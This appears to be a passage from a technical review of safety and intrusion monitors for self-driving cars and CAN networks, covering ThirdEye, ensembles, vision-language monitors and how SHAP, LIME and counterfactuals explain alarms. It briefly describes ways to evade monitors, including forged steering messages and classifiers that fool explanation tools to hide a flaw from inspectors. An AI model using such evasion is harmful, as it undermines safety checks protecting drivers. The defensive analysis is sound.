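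The limit on false alarms also requires exchangeability, which means that the order of the images carries no information. Images from a single drive violate this. At 20 images a second, a minute under a dark cloud gives 1,200 similar images, and if one of them has a small p-value, most of the others will too. Even if the false alarm rate is right on average over many drives, a single drive may have no false alarms or hundreds.

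Single images are thus a poor basis for an alarm, and a review, *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), calls for detecting shifts in the data as a whole as well as odd single inputs. Koutsoukos, in *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, combines many p-values into a martingale, a running product that does not tend to grow as long as the data are normal. A simple version starts at 1 and multiplies the product by 0.5/√*p* for each p-value. A p-value of 0.25 leaves the product unchanged, one of 0.81 multiplies it by 0.56, and one of 0.01 multiplies it by 5. A single p-value of 0.01 is unremarkable, but ten in a row raise the product to almost 10 million. Koutsoukos's version averages over a range of exponents instead of using only the square root, then applies a cumulative-sum test like SAVIOR's.

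His formula for the p-value leaves out the extra 1. This hardly matters in the example above, because 9/999 is about 0.009. But an image that scores higher than every stored one gets a p-value of exactly 0, and computing the product then requires dividing by zero.

Koutsoukos handles the correlation between images in two ways. In one version, the autoencoder rebuilds the same image many times with small random variations, and each copy gives a p-value. Because all the copies come from one image, a rare but harmless image can give them all small p-values. The other version uses the p-values of the last few images and assumes that these images differ only by noise over such a short time. In a test on airport photographs, where people were the class missing from the training data, a related monitor reached an AUC of about 0.85.

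An autoencoder also loses fine details that may not affect the driving model. Koutsoukos therefore multiplies the reconstruction error by a saliency map, which shows how strongly each pixel influences the driving model's output. This gives an error on a lane line much more weight than an error in the sky.

### How an attention map becomes a score

One way to make a saliency map, also called an attention map, is to compute the gradient of the driving model's steering angle with respect to each pixel in the input image. If brightening a lane-line pixel by 0.01 changes the angle by 0.02 degrees, the gradient at that pixel is 2 degrees per unit of brightness. If a pixel in the sky has no effect, its gradient is 0.

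Mohseni, Jagadeesh and Wang (2019), in *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems*, trained a second network to predict the driving model's steering error from its attention maps. They used 54,000 images from one forward camera and a mapping method that combines the activity of the network's layers. The maps came from a deliberately undertrained driving model, because an accurate one makes too few mistakes to learn from. A steering error above five degrees counted as a failure. At steering-wheel angles up to 30 degrees, the predictor detected 42% of failures from the maps, against 18% when the same network received camera images. Between 30 and 60 degrees, it detected 56% from the maps and 51% from the images, and between 60 and 90 degrees it detected 68% from either. Mohseni and colleagues give no false alarm rates with these figures, which matters because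 a predictor that always raised an alarm would detect 100% of failures.

Stocco, Nunes and colleagues (2022) built their monitor, ThirdEye, on the same idea, and it needs no examples of failures. They observed that during normal driving, the attention map tends to show two bright clusters on the edges of the lane. Shortly before a failure, some of the brightness spreads to the background.

ThirdEye computes its maps with SmoothGrad. Gradients can differ sharply between two nearly identical images, so a single map is noisy. SmoothGrad makes 20 copies of the camera image, adds different random noise to each, computes a gradient map for every copy and averages the 20 maps. If the fluctuations in the maps are independent, averaging reduces them by a factor of about 4.5, the square root of 20. Averaging preserves the influence of the lane lines because it appears in every map.

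The monitor then reduces each map to a single number, which can be the map's mean brightness, its change from the previous map, or the error of an autoencoder trained to rebuild maps from normal driving.

The reasons given for the mean and change scores do not quite match their formulas. Stocco and colleagues expect attention to be weaker and more scattered before a failure, which should lower the mean, but ThirdEye raises an alarm only when a score is too high. The change score adds up the signed differences between the pixels of two maps. If brightness moves from the lane to the trees and the total stays the same, the differences cancel and the score is zero. The team fits a Gamma distribution to the scores, which requires positive numbers, so its program presumably drops the signs. The autoencoder score is the easiest of the three to justify because it responds to an unusual pattern in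 either direction.

To avoid alarms from a single odd image, ThirdEye divides the drive into short windows and uses either the highest or the average score in each. It fits a Gamma distribution to the window scores from normal driving and sets the threshold at the 95th percentile, which allows false alarms in 5% of those windows. If the scores from normal driving had a mean of 2 and a variance of 1, the threshold would be about 3.9. A bell-shaped normal distribution with the same mean and variance would put it at 3.6, and nearly 7% of the Gamma-distributed scores would exceed that.

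### ThirdEye against SelfOracle

Stocco and colleagues tested ThirdEye in the Udacity simulator on DAVE-2, a common driving model, trained for sunny weather. They recorded 71 laps with 349 failures. In 21 laps the simulator added darkness, rain, snow or fog, or darkness together with one of the other three, and changed the light to match. In 30 milder laps it added only rain, snow or fog, at ten strengths each, without changing the light. The other 20 laps were sunny but used faulty versions of DAVE-2, which a program had altered to imitate common development mistakes such as wrongly labelled training data. These versions caused 66% of the failures.

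The table shows results for the version of the change score with the best recall, which takes the highest value in each one-second window. SelfOracle used the same windows. Each figure is an average over windows one, two and three seconds before the failure.

| Cause of the failures | ThirdEye recall | ThirdEye precision | SelfOracle recall | SelfOracle precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darkness or severe weather | 100% | 30% | 87% | 23% |
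| Milder rain, fog or snow | 96% | 34% | 98% | 23% |
| Altered driving models | 100% | 69% | 74% | 48% |
| All | 99% | 44% | 86% | 31% |

The car travelled at 30 miles per hour, so a warning three seconds before a failure leaves about 40 metres. However, ThirdEye's precision was 44%, so more than half of its alarms were false. In mild weather, SelfOracle missed fewer failures than ThirdEye. ThirdEye's recall fell to 67% when it used the average score in each window, well below SelfOracle's recall with the highest score.

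ThirdEye and SelfOracle differ most clearly on the laps with altered driving models. These laps show an ordinary sunny road, so a monitor that examines only the image has nothing unusual to detect until the car starts to leave its lane. SelfOracle's recall on these laps was 97% one second before the failure but only 54% three seconds before, while ThirdEye's was 100% at both times. In one example, an altered model missed a right-hand bend. ThirdEye's score rose above its threshold a few seconds before the car left the road, and SelfOracle's only afterwards.

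But the team used the original DAVE-2 both to set ThirdEye's threshold and to measure false alarms in normal laps. An altered network may produce unusual attention maps for the whole lap. An alarm that stayed on throughout would count as predicting every failure, and it would add no false alarms because those were measured with the original network. ThirdEye's perfect recall may therefore come partly from detecting that the network had changed. That could still be useful against an attacker who replaces the driving model's files, although a hash check would detect the change more simply.

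The overall improvement is probably smaller than the team reports. Its main measure is *F*₃, which combines precision *P* and recall *R* and gives recall more weight:

*F*₃ = 10*PR* / (9*P* + *R*)

For the laps with darkness or severe weather, Stocco and colleagues report an *F*₃ of 80% for ThirdEye and 33% for SelfOracle, an improvement of 142%. But SelfOracle's precision and recall in the table above, 23% and 87%, give an *F*₃ of about 68%, which would reduce the improvement to about 18%. An average over several weather conditions need not match the formula exactly, but ThirdEye's precision and recall do give its reported 80%.

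None of the 349 failures involved an attacker. Unlike weather or development mistakes, an attacker can adapt to the monitor by looking for an image that changes the steering angle but leaves the attention map nearly normal. Mohseni and colleagues mention earlier work in which networks used saliency maps to detect images altered by attackers, and other work showing that complex attacks can defeat such defences. It remains unclear whether ThirdEye would detect a sticker or a projected lane line.

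### Disagreement between copies of the driving model

Stocco and his colleague Paolo Tonella later tested another measure on the same laps, in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024). The researchers trained several copies of the driving model from different random starting points. The copies should agree on images similar to those they learned from and disagree on unfamiliar ones. If five copies output 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 2.0 degrees, their standard deviation is about 0.06 degrees. If they output 2, −5, 8, 0 and 5, the mean is still 2 but the standard deviation is 4.4, and the monitor raises an alarm.

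This method, called a deep ensemble, detected most failures without any false alarms. An alternative that needs less computation uses a single network and randomly switches off some of its neurons each time it processes an image. The two methods predicted 6% to 15% more failures than SelfOracle and ThirdEye. Again, a team was testing its own new methods, this time against its own older ones, in the same simulator and with the same driving model.

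Grewal and colleagues call ThirdEye's scores only a proxy for the driving model's uncertainty, and they say attention maps take a lot of computation to produce on the road. At ten images a second, SmoothGrad needs 200 runs of the driving model and 200 gradient calculations every second. An ensemble of five models needs 50 runs and no gradients, but the car must keep all five models in memory. The 2022 paper had rejected measures of uncertainty as too slow and too hard to add to an existing model. An ensemble avoids the difficulty of adding them because it leaves the network's design unchanged.

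### Attribution patterns on other networks

Attribution has also been used in intrusion detection for the Internet of Things, networks of connected sensors, cameras and household devices. The model under attack there is a classifier that sorts network traffic into harmless and malicious, and the attacker makes small changes to malicious traffic so that the classifier accepts it. In *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of IoT Intrusion Detection via SHAP-Based Attribution Fingerprinting*, Sharma, Xue and colleagues (2025) built a second detector that examines how the classifier reaches its result.

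They used SHAP, which divides a network's output among its input features. If the classifier outputs 0.1 for average traffic and 0.9 for a particular sample, the features' attributions must add up to the difference of 0.8. For example, packet size might contribute 0.5, the protocol 0.4 and the time between packets −0.1. An autoencoder learned to rebuild the attributions of unaltered traffic, and a large rebuilding error raised an alarm.

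The attacks strongly changed the attributions. In one attack, the time between packets rose from 33rd to 2nd in the team's ranking of 39 features. The detector raised 45 false alarms on 10,000 unaltered samples. In three standard attacks, it missed 52, 0 and 96 of 10,000 altered samples, a recall of 0.990 to 1.000. A comparison detector raised 265 false alarms and missed up to 3,351 altered samples.

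These results are much better than ThirdEye's, and unlike ThirdEye's they come from deliberate attacks. But the attacker optimised the changes only against the classifier, not the detector that examined the attributions. The published attributions for two of the three attacks are identical to four decimal places for every feature, which is hardly possible for two different methods, so one set is probably a copying mistake. The closest equivalent in a car would be a classifier for CAN messages, which also has a limited number of numerical inputs. A camera image has tens of thousands of inputs, so the attributions take more computation and normal patterns are harder to learn.

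### Whether a monitor needs access to the model's internal state

ThirdEye beat a monitor that used only the camera image. But a monitor can also use the car's speed, the route instruction and the driving model's output without access to the model's internal state. Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, tested whether adding the internal state helps a monitor that already has this information.

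They measured each monitor by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the same AUC that Bezemskij and colleagues used for their robot. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen normal case, so a monitor with an AUROC of 0.868 ranks about 87 of 100 such pairs correctly.

Advani and colleagues studied two networks. LaneSegNet maps the surrounding lanes from camera images, and they counted it as failing when its lane lines were on average more than half a metre from the true ones. VAD plans the car's path for the next three seconds, and they counted it as failing when that path was on average more than two metres from the one a human driver took. For each network, they trained one monitor on the numbers inside the network and another on observable data. For VAD, the observable data were only 24 numbers describing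 the route instruction, the car's state of motion and six points on the planned path.

| Network | Internal state only | Observable data only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaneSegNet | 0.780 | 0.825 | 0.811 |
| VAD | 0.868 | 0.924 | 0.917 |

The monitors with observable data did better in both cases, and adding the internal state did not improve them. For LaneSegNet, adding it changed AUROC by an estimated −0.014 (95% confidence interval −0.035 to +0.008). The audit therefore does not rule out a small benefit for these monitors, but it makes a large one unlikely.

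VAD's result has a weakness because the failure is defined partly by the planned path, so a monitor that reads the path already has part of the answer. Advani and colleagues therefore repeated the test with failures that depend on information the monitor did not have, such as the edge of the road. For paths that crossed the edge, the monitor scored 0.818 with observable data and 0.780 with internal state. For paths that came within a metre of another road user, the scores were almost equal, at 0.703 and 0.705.

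Whether VAD's internal state appeared to help depended on the baseline. In a test that also counted collisions as failures, the internal state scored 0.844, higher than the car's motion and the route instruction (0.753) or the planned path and the route instruction (0.815). But the motion, the path and the instruction together scored 0.900. ThirdEye has been compared only with the weaker kind of baseline. A faulty driving model probably steers less smoothly before it leaves the road, and a monitor that reads only the steering angles might detect this. Stocco and colleagues did not compare ThirdEye with such a monitor.

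Advani and colleagues tested activations, the numbers that a network computes on the way to its output, so their audit leaves open whether attention maps are useful. An attention map shows how the output would change if the image changed slightly. Two driving models can output the same angle for the same image, one because of the lane lines and the other because of a shadow, and the angle alone does not reveal the difference. The audit also used recorded drives, in which the car did not follow VAD's plans, and its monitors learned from labelled failures, which ThirdEye does not need. Researchers could still apply the audit's test to attention maps by adding them to a monitor that already has the car's motion and commands and measuring whether it improves.

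Monitors that look only for novelty had less encouraging results. Advani and colleagues also scored how unusual VAD's internal image data were, much as SelfOracle scores the image itself. For failures that included collisions, this score had an AUROC of 0.500, no better than chance. A second novelty score, from VAD's top-down representation of the scene, had an AUROC of 0.526. The novelty scores worked better for LaneSegNet, reaching up to 0.729. The test drives probably resembled the training drives, so there may have been little novelty to find, and snow or an attack might give a different result. Still, many failures happened on familiar roads, where a monitor for unfamiliar input cannot be expected to predict them.

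High scores can also have a simpler explanation. Advani and colleagues counted a planned path as a failure if its final direction was more than ten degrees off, and the route instruction alone scored 0.795 at predicting these failures. Such errors are rare on straight roads and common in turns, so an instruction to turn is already a good warning. Among sharp turns, where a warning would be most useful, all the monitors performed close to chance.

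Older work also supports using observable data. Kuhn (2022), in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Systems*, a thesis written with BMW, used only data from outside the driving model to predict when a human would have to take over from the automated system. Predictions were right in 78.8% of cases using the car's state, 79.6% using the planned paths, 85.1% using camera images and 89.1% using all three. Seven seconds ahead, the combination still predicted over 86% of takeovers, with a false alarm rate below 15%.

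A monitor that has only the planned path, the steering and the car's motion would miss an attack that projects fake lane lines, as RAIDS would. An attention map could in principle show that the steering depends on an unusual part of the image. But convincing fake lines would influence the steering as real ones do, so the map might look normal too.

### Monitors that use vision-language models

Some scenes are unusual only because they combine familiar things in a strange way, such as a lorry carrying a set of traffic lights. Researchers call this a semantic anomaly, and reconstruction error is a poor way to find it. Since 2025 several teams have instead tried vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text. *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?* (2025) applies one to real driving data as a safety net during the drive.

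An unusual scene does not always call for an alarm, because the car may handle it correctly. *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the vision-language model to infer what the car should do from a video clip that does not show what the car did next. The monitor then compares the inferred action with the car's actual motion. RAIDS compares the road with the steering message in a similar way, but it cannot work out, for example, that a police officer's hand signal overrides a green light.

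This monitor judged 83.0% of 235 video clips correctly, against 74.5% for a version that judged the video in one step. Recall rose from 0.536 to 0.773. These figures imply that 110 clips showed wrong behaviour and 125 showed correct behaviour. The two-step monitor missed 25 of the 110, while the one-step version missed 51, but it raised 15 false alarms instead of 9. The clips are artificially generated, so the team had to estimate the car's motion from them. A real car's own sensors would measure its motion more accurately.

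Vision-language models can miss most unsafe paths when asked directly whether a path is safe. *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested two such models on planned paths in the simulator CARLA. Adding a small trained component and conformal calibration on similar scenes raised the share of unsafe paths flagged from about 5% to 89.6% for one model and from about 39% to 88.4% for the other. The paper acknowledges that its images come from continuous drives and are therefore correlated, which breaks the exchangeability that conformal methods require. The 90% target is therefore not guaranteed, although the tests came close to it.

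Speed is the other obstacle. Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, ran a model with seven billion parameters once or twice a second alongside the driving software. They cut the time per answer to about half a second, roughly 50 times faster than the unoptimised version, partly by storing the model's numbers with less precision. A car at 15 m/s travels 7.5 metres while it waits for one answer, so such a monitor can warn of a strange scene ahead but is too slow to catch a forged steering command. With one common lower-precision format, recall fell to 10.6%, so engineers need to test the compressed model that will run in the car rather than rely on results from the full one.

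## Explaining an alarm: which signal, which moment, which cause

An alarm means only that a monitor's score has passed a threshold, which is not enough to act on. A complete explanation names the signal that departed from normal, when it did so, the value the monitor expected, and the likely cause.

Suppose a car's software sends a steering request over the CAN bus every 20 milliseconds, and a monitor raises an alarm during this invented stretch of the log:

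| Time (ms) | Requested steering-wheel angle |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0° |
| 20 | 2.1° |
| 40 | 2.0° |
| 43 | 14.0° |
| 60 | 2.1° |
| 63 | 14.0° |

A steering request at 43 ms triggered the alarm. The monitor had predicted that the next request would arrive at 60 ms, with an angle of about 2 degrees. The likely cause is a second sender that adds a forged request after each genuine one.

### Two questions about one alarm

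An engineer who built the monitor wants to know why its score passed the threshold, and an explanation is correct if it matches the program's calculation. A technician with the car in the workshop wants to know what happened to the car, so an explanation that blames a forged message, for example, is correct if that message really reached the bus.

An explanation that answers the engineer's question well can be useless to the technician. Suppose the monitor learned from its training data that attacks coincide with traffic on one bus, and raised this alarm because that bus was busy. An explanation that named the bus would be accurate and would reveal a defect in the monitor to the engineer, but the technician would look in the wrong place. The common explanation methods all answer the engineer's question.

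### Shapley values

SHAP, the attribution method that Sharma and colleagues used on network traffic, is based on Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a gain among players. Here the players are the detector's input features. Suppose a simple detector has two features: whether a message arrived early, and whether the steering angle jumped. It gives a score of 1 if neither is true, 5 if only the first is true, 3 if only the second is true, and 10 if both are true. The forged request at 43 ms scores 10, which is above the threshold of 6, so it raises an alarm.

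Each feature's contribution depends on which one is added first. If the early arrival is added first, it contributes 4 points (from 1 to 5), and the jump then contributes 5 (from 5 to 10). If the jump is added first, it contributes 2 points, and the early arrival then contributes 7. The Shapley value is the average over both orders, which is 5.5 for the early arrival and 3.5 for the jump. Together they make up the 9 points between the normal score and the alarm.

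For any number of features, the value of feature *i* is

*φᵢ* = Σ |*S*|! (|*F*| − |*S*| − 1)! / |*F*|! · [*f*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *f*(*S*)]

Here *F* is the set of all features, *f* is the detector's score when only the listed features are present, and the sum covers every set *S* that leaves out feature *i*. The factorials weight each set by the fraction of all feature orderings in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. With two features there are two such sets, each with a weight of 1/2.

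A detector cannot run with a feature missing, so SHAP replaces the missing feature with values from background data, often recordings of normal driving. The number of feature sets doubles with each added feature. With 82 features there are more than 10²⁴ sets, so programs estimate SHAP values instead of computing them exactly.

*Building Trust in Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems Through XAI Methods* (Fu, 2026), a bachelor's thesis from Leiden University, applies SHAP to a neural network that classifies windows of 64 CAN messages as normal or malicious. Each message has 82 features, including its data bytes, the bus that carried it, and the time since the last message with the same identifier on that bus. The recordings came from a car built in 2020 with ten CAN buses.

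In one replay attack, in which the attacker re-sends recorded messages, the network's score was 2.473. The average for 200 normal windows was −6.912. As probabilities of an attack, these are about 92% and 0.1%, and the alarm threshold was 78.5%. The short gap between messages with the same identifier contributed 8.28 of the 9.385 points of difference, or 88%. (Fu puts the share at roughly three quarters, which does not match these numbers.)

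This explanation names the signal but leaves out most of what a technician needs. SHAP computes a contribution for each of the 64 messages, but Fu's chart adds them up, so it does not show which message came early. It also gives the gap as −0.417, a standardised value meaning "shorter than average", instead of in milliseconds beside the normal interval.

A shorter-than-average gap can also lower the score, as it did in one masquerade attack that the network missed. A feature's contribution depends on the other features in the window, so an explanation of one alarm does not give a general rule.

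### LIME

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) explains a single alarm with the coefficients of a linear formula. It makes altered copies of the input, runs the detector on each, and fits the formula to the scores, giving more weight to copies closer to the original.

The two-feature detector has only four possible inputs. Suppose the original has a weight of 1, the two copies with one feature changed have a weight of 1/2 each, and the copy with both changed has a weight of 1/4. The best-fitting formula has coefficients of 6 for the early arrival and 4 for the jump. With equal weights, the coefficients are 5.5 and 3.5, the same as the Shapley values. If the altered copies have very small weights, the coefficients approach 7 and 5, which are the drops in score when each feature is changed alone.

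The early arrival ranks first in every case, but the size of its contribution depends on a setting that the user chooses. No linear formula fits this detector exactly, because the two features together add 3 points more than the sum of what each adds alone. When there are many features, LIME also draws its copies at random, so two runs on the same alarm can rank the features differently.

### The smallest change that would have cancelled the alarm

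A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the input that would have prevented the alarm. Wickramasinghe, Marino and colleagues (2022), in *RX-ADS*, used this approach for CAN traffic. Their detector is an autoencoder trained on attack-free windows, with features such as the number of messages, the number of different identifiers and the average time between messages. If the rebuilding error of a window *x′* is too high, a program searches for an altered window *x″* that solves

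minimise ‖*x′* − *x″*‖²  subject to  *J*(*x″*) ≤ *T*  and  *x*min ≤ *x″* ≤ *x*max

where *J* is the rebuilding error, *T* is the threshold, and *x*min and *x*max are the smallest and largest values in the training data. The difference between *x′* and *x″* is the explanation.

Suppose a simpler detector uses only the number of steering requests per second and the largest jump between two of them. In normal driving, the count averages 50 with a standard deviation of 4, and the jump averages 2 degrees with a standard deviation of 2. A window during the attack has 98 requests and a jump of 12 degrees, which are 12 and 5 standard deviations above average. If the score is the sum of the squares of these two deviations, this window's score is 169. If the alarm threshold is 25, the nearest window that would not raise an alarm has about 68 requests and a jump of about 6 degrees.

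Neither number matches the monitor's expected values of 50 and 2. A counterfactual gives a value at the edge of what the detector accepts, so it understates how far the signal is from normal.

The limits in the formula can also change the explanation. Suppose the training data included jumps of 11 degrees but no window with more than 58 requests. The count must then fall to 58, while the jump only has to shrink from 12 degrees to about 11. The same alarm now appears to come almost entirely from the count.

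Wickramasinghe and colleagues tested RX-ADS on recordings from a Kia Soul and a Hyundai Sonata. They averaged the explanations separately for floods of top-priority messages and for fuzzing, which sends random identifiers and data. A high number of top-priority messages appeared in the explanations for the flood but not in those for fuzzing. This difference could help someone reading the explanations tell the two attacks apart, although the detector itself only separates normal from abnormal.

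The team checked the explanations against earlier descriptions of the same recordings, which is a fairly weak test. In the Hyundai recordings, for example, the explanations link both attacks to longer average gaps between messages, which the team attributes to collisions on the bus. The recordings also contain long gaps during the attacks, which the team trimmed before the tests, but any that remained would have produced the same explanation.

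These tests also show why it can be hard to tell from an alarm exactly when a forged message arrived. Some windows that fell between forged messages still differed clearly from normal driving, so the team raised the threshold until the detector accepted them. An alarm in such a window would come from an after-effect of the attack.

### Scores that contain their own explanation

SHAP, LIME and counterfactuals all need extra computation after the alarm. Some detectors avoid this because their score is already a sum or average over individual signals. *X-SPUR* (Kim and Jeong, 2026) presents one for automotive Ethernet, a network faster than CAN that carries camera video, clock signals and, in some cars, CAN messages wrapped in Ethernet packets.

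X-SPUR converts each packet's fields, such as its length and destination port, into short pieces of text called tokens. A language model trained only on normal traffic predicts each token from the ones before it. The surprise of a token is −ln *P*, where *P* is the probability the model gave it. A probability of 0.9 gives a surprise of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.001 gives about 6.9.

An attack may change only a few fields, so for each window of up to ten packets, X-SPUR computes the average surprise of the most surprising 5% of tokens and of the most surprising 3%. If 7 of 255 tokens have a surprise of 12 and the rest have 0.1, the average over the whole window is only 0.43, but the average of the top 3% is 12. X-SPUR smooths both averages over 63 neighbouring windows, compares them with normal values for the same type of traffic, and raises an alarm if either is too far from normal.

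To explain an alarm, X-SPUR averages the surprise of the tokens in each field. In a flood of wrapped CAN messages, the destination port was the most surprising field. The forged packets used port 60000, which never occurred in normal traffic, and its surprise was close to 12, which corresponds to a probability of about six in a million. Replayed messages had ordinary ports and addresses, and only their contents were surprising. False clock messages changed the usual alternation of 60-byte and 90-byte packets, so the packet length was surprising.

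Forged video packets were the hardest to explain and to detect. They reset a media timestamp that is almost unpredictable even in normal traffic, so the timestamp's surprise hardly rose. X-SPUR missed 15.8% of the windows with this attack, compared with at most 0.14% for each of the other four. The same fields caused most of the false alarms, and two video streams produced 5,869 of the 9,646. An engineer who reads the explanations can therefore see where the model needs work.

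The explanation uses the surprise values before smoothing, so it leaves out part of the calculation. Without smoothing, X-SPUR would have missed 97% of the forged video windows, so many of these alarms depend on neighbouring windows as well as the one in the explanation. X-SPUR also raises an alarm when surprise is unusually low, which a list of the most surprising fields cannot explain. Kim and Jeong write that surprise indicates deviation but does not establish malice.

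X-SPUR's overall AUC was 0.9987, but in five other runs with different random starting points it averaged 0.9939 and never exceeded 0.9985. The share of missed windows also depends on a threshold that Kim and Jeong chose using the test labels. They show explanations for selected examples but don't report how often the top field is correct.

### Testing the explanations

*On Evaluating Black-Box Explainable AI Methods for Enhancing Anomaly Detection* (2024), by a team in Indianapolis, compares SHAP and LIME on two driving data sets. One, VeReMi, contains simulated messages between vehicles, which the team reduced to six features for position and speed. The other has ten features, such as lane alignment and message order. The team trained six kinds of classifier on each set and rated the explanations by six measures.

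| Measure | Test | Better method overall |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive accuracy | Remove the top features and measure how far the classifier's accuracy falls | SHAP |
| Sparsity | Check whether a few features receive most of the score | SHAP |
| Stability | Repeat the explanation and compare the top features | SHAP |
| Efficiency | Measure the running time | LIME |
| Robustness | Try to hide the decisive feature with a manipulated classifier | LIME |
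| Completeness | Change the top features and check whether the classification changes | Neither |

The total of three to two means little, because different users care about different measures and some measures are easy to misread. For example, SHAP's best sparsity score on VeReMi, 0.95, was for a support vector machine that did not really distinguish attacks from normal samples. In the team's tuning results, this classifier had an accuracy of 0.67, a precision of 0.67 and a recall of 1.00, which is possible only if it labelled practically every sample as an attack. Its accuracy also stayed the same when the team removed the top four features.

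A more serious objection is that an explanation may be unfaithful, meaning that it does not match the detector's calculation. In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues replaced the learned weights of image classifiers with random numbers and found that some popular attention-map methods still produced nearly the same picture. A map that barely changes when the network loses everything it learned cannot show why the network gave its answer. Engineers can run the same check on an intrusion detector. They can also remove or change the feature ranked most important and measure the effect, as the Indianapolis team did.

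Explanations can also change from one run to the next. SHAP was more consistent than LIME in most of the Indianapolis tests. These tests compared the top three of six features, or the top five of ten, across repeated runs. Two random selections would agree on half of those features on average, so only a score well above 0.5 is good evidence of stability. A simple precaution is to repeat the explanation several times and report only the features that keep appearing.

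LIME was faster than SHAP with most classifiers, but the difference may not matter much, because a car can respond to an alarm before the explanation is ready and a workshop can wait several minutes for it. X-SPUR needs little extra computation to explain an alarm, but its detector could not keep up with the test traffic on a Jetson AGX Orin, a small computer for robots and vehicles. It processed about 228 windows a second, while the traffic produced about 1,973. Smoothing also needs 31 later windows, and the median wait for them was 466 milliseconds.

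Manipulation is harder to address. LIME and some versions of SHAP run the detector on artificial inputs that look different from real traffic. Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that a manipulated classifier can recognise these inputs and apply a harmless rule to them while using a biased rule on real data. The Indianapolis team repeated the attack with a classifier that used only one position feature. SHAP ranked an invented column first, although it had no effect on real decisions. LIME ranked another position feature first on VeReMi and the invented column first on the other data set.

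In VeReMi, the decisive feature often still ranked second or third, which the team regards as a chance for an analyst to notice the attack. This is not very reassuring when the data have only six real features. On the road, the attack would require access to the detector, and an attacker with that access could switch it off instead. The attack is more dangerous when a supplier wants to hide a weakness from an outside inspector. An inspector can make this harder by testing the detector on real recordings that differ in only one respect, such as message timing.

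### Finding shortcuts before release

Explanations have so far been most useful for finding defects in a detector before anyone installs it in a car. One common defect is relying on a shortcut, a pattern that separates attacks from normal traffic in the training data but not elsewhere.

Fu looked for shortcuts with TRUSTEE, a program that trains a decision tree to imitate the neural network. The simplest tree had a single rule, which raised an alarm if two messages with the same identifier arrived on the same bus within 3.41 milliseconds. It agreed with the network on 96.1% of 10,000 windows, but a rule that never raised an alarm would have agreed on 89%. The tree reproduced only 66% of the network's alarms, so it describes the network's main rule fairly well but not the whole network.

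A larger tree had a second rule, which raised an alarm if the window contained any message from bus 9. Of the 147 test windows that this rule flagged, 140 contained attacks through UDS, the protocol for diagnosing and reprogramming ECUs. SHAP ranked bus 9 first among the 82 features in the windows that this rule flagged, and 73rd in those that the timing rule flagged. The tree and SHAP work differently, but both revealed the same shortcut.

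| Attack | Share of attack windows detected | Main features in the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Flood | 99.9% | Short gap between messages |
| Diagnostic commands (UDS) | 99.5% | Traffic on bus 9 |
| Replay | 93.0% | Short gap between messages |
| Fuzzing | 67.6% | Many identifier and data bytes |
| Masquerade | 10.7% | None consistent in the two missed windows examined |

The detection rates alone would have shown the weakness against masquerade attacks, and the explanations suggested a plausible reason for it, which is that a masquerade keeps the normal timing. The bus 9 problem did not show up in the rates, since the network detected almost all of the diagnostic attacks. But the network might miss the same attack on another bus, or raise an alarm when a mechanic runs an ordinary diagnostic session on bus 9. Fu did not retrain the network without the bus feature, so it is unclear how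 much of the 99.5% depends on that feature.

In their master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, *Explainable AI for Network Intrusion Detection in Modern In-Vehicle Networks*, Tian and Wang (2026) also changed the detector. Their explanations showed that the detector used message timing sensibly but relied on data patterns peculiar to the recordings. In one test, they trained a network only on floods of all-zero messages. Its F1 score, which weights precision and recall equally, was 0 on floods of messages containing other data.

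They then retrained the network with a method called Right for the Right Reasons, in which engineers mark features the network should not use and training penalizes any influence those features have on the output. Penalizing the data bytes raised the F1 score to 0.61. That is a real gain, but the detector is still weak, since even with perfect precision its recall would be only 44%. Adding floods with other data to the training set might have worked as well. Both remedies require an engineer to know about the shortcut first.

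Some evidence also supports using explanations during the drive. RX-ADS produced different explanations for floods and fuzzing, and X-SPUR highlighted fields that fit most of its attacks. Tian and Wang grouped attacks by how unusual each feature was, which separated floods from fuzzing. Replayed messages and spoofed ones, which imitate valid messages with false data, remained hard to separate. These methods succeeded mostly on attacks that are also easy to detect, and none of the studies measured whether a recipient drew the right conclusion from an explanation.

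The evidence that explanations help with debugging is also weak. It comes mainly from two student theses, only one of which shows that a detector improved. But an engineer can test a suspected shortcut by removing the feature or collecting new data, so a misleading explanation wastes some time. These tests aren't possible during a drive.

### From a log to a sentence

For the invented steering alarm, SHAP might produce a line such as "time since last message with the same identifier: −0.4, contribution +8.3". A technician cannot do much with this line. Turning it into a usable sentence takes several steps, and SHAP performs only the first.

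The contribution identifies the timing of one message identifier as the main reason for the alarm. The raw log records the identifier and data only as numbers, so the monitor needs the carmaker's signal file to translate them into "steering request" and "14 degrees". Fu mentions an earlier detector, X-CANIDS, that uses such a file to name the signals and ECUs involved in an attack.

The monitor then searches the log for the first message that broke the pattern, the one at 43 ms. The alarm may have come later, for instance because the detector waited for a full window. The expected values come from the normal 20 ms interval and the neighbouring requests, which all carried about 2 degrees.

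Identifying the likely cause requires evidence beyond the detector's score. The genuine requests continued on schedule, so nobody silenced the steering software. A faulty ECU that sent each message twice would normally repeat the same angle, but the extra messages carried a different one, which makes a second sender more likely. Cho and Shin's clock fingerprint might not identify the sender, because forged messages that always follow genuine ones by 3 ms arrive at nearly the same intervals. The monitor can still check whether a diagnostic session was open at the time.

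With this information, the monitor could report: "From 14:02:31.043, an extra steering request for 14 degrees appeared 3 ms after each normal 2-degree request. This suggests that another device is sending forged messages. Check the diagnostic port for an unfamiliar adapter, then check the software of the other control units." The technician can test this explanation by unplugging the adapter and seeing whether the extra requests stop.

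## After the alarm: what the car does and whom it tells

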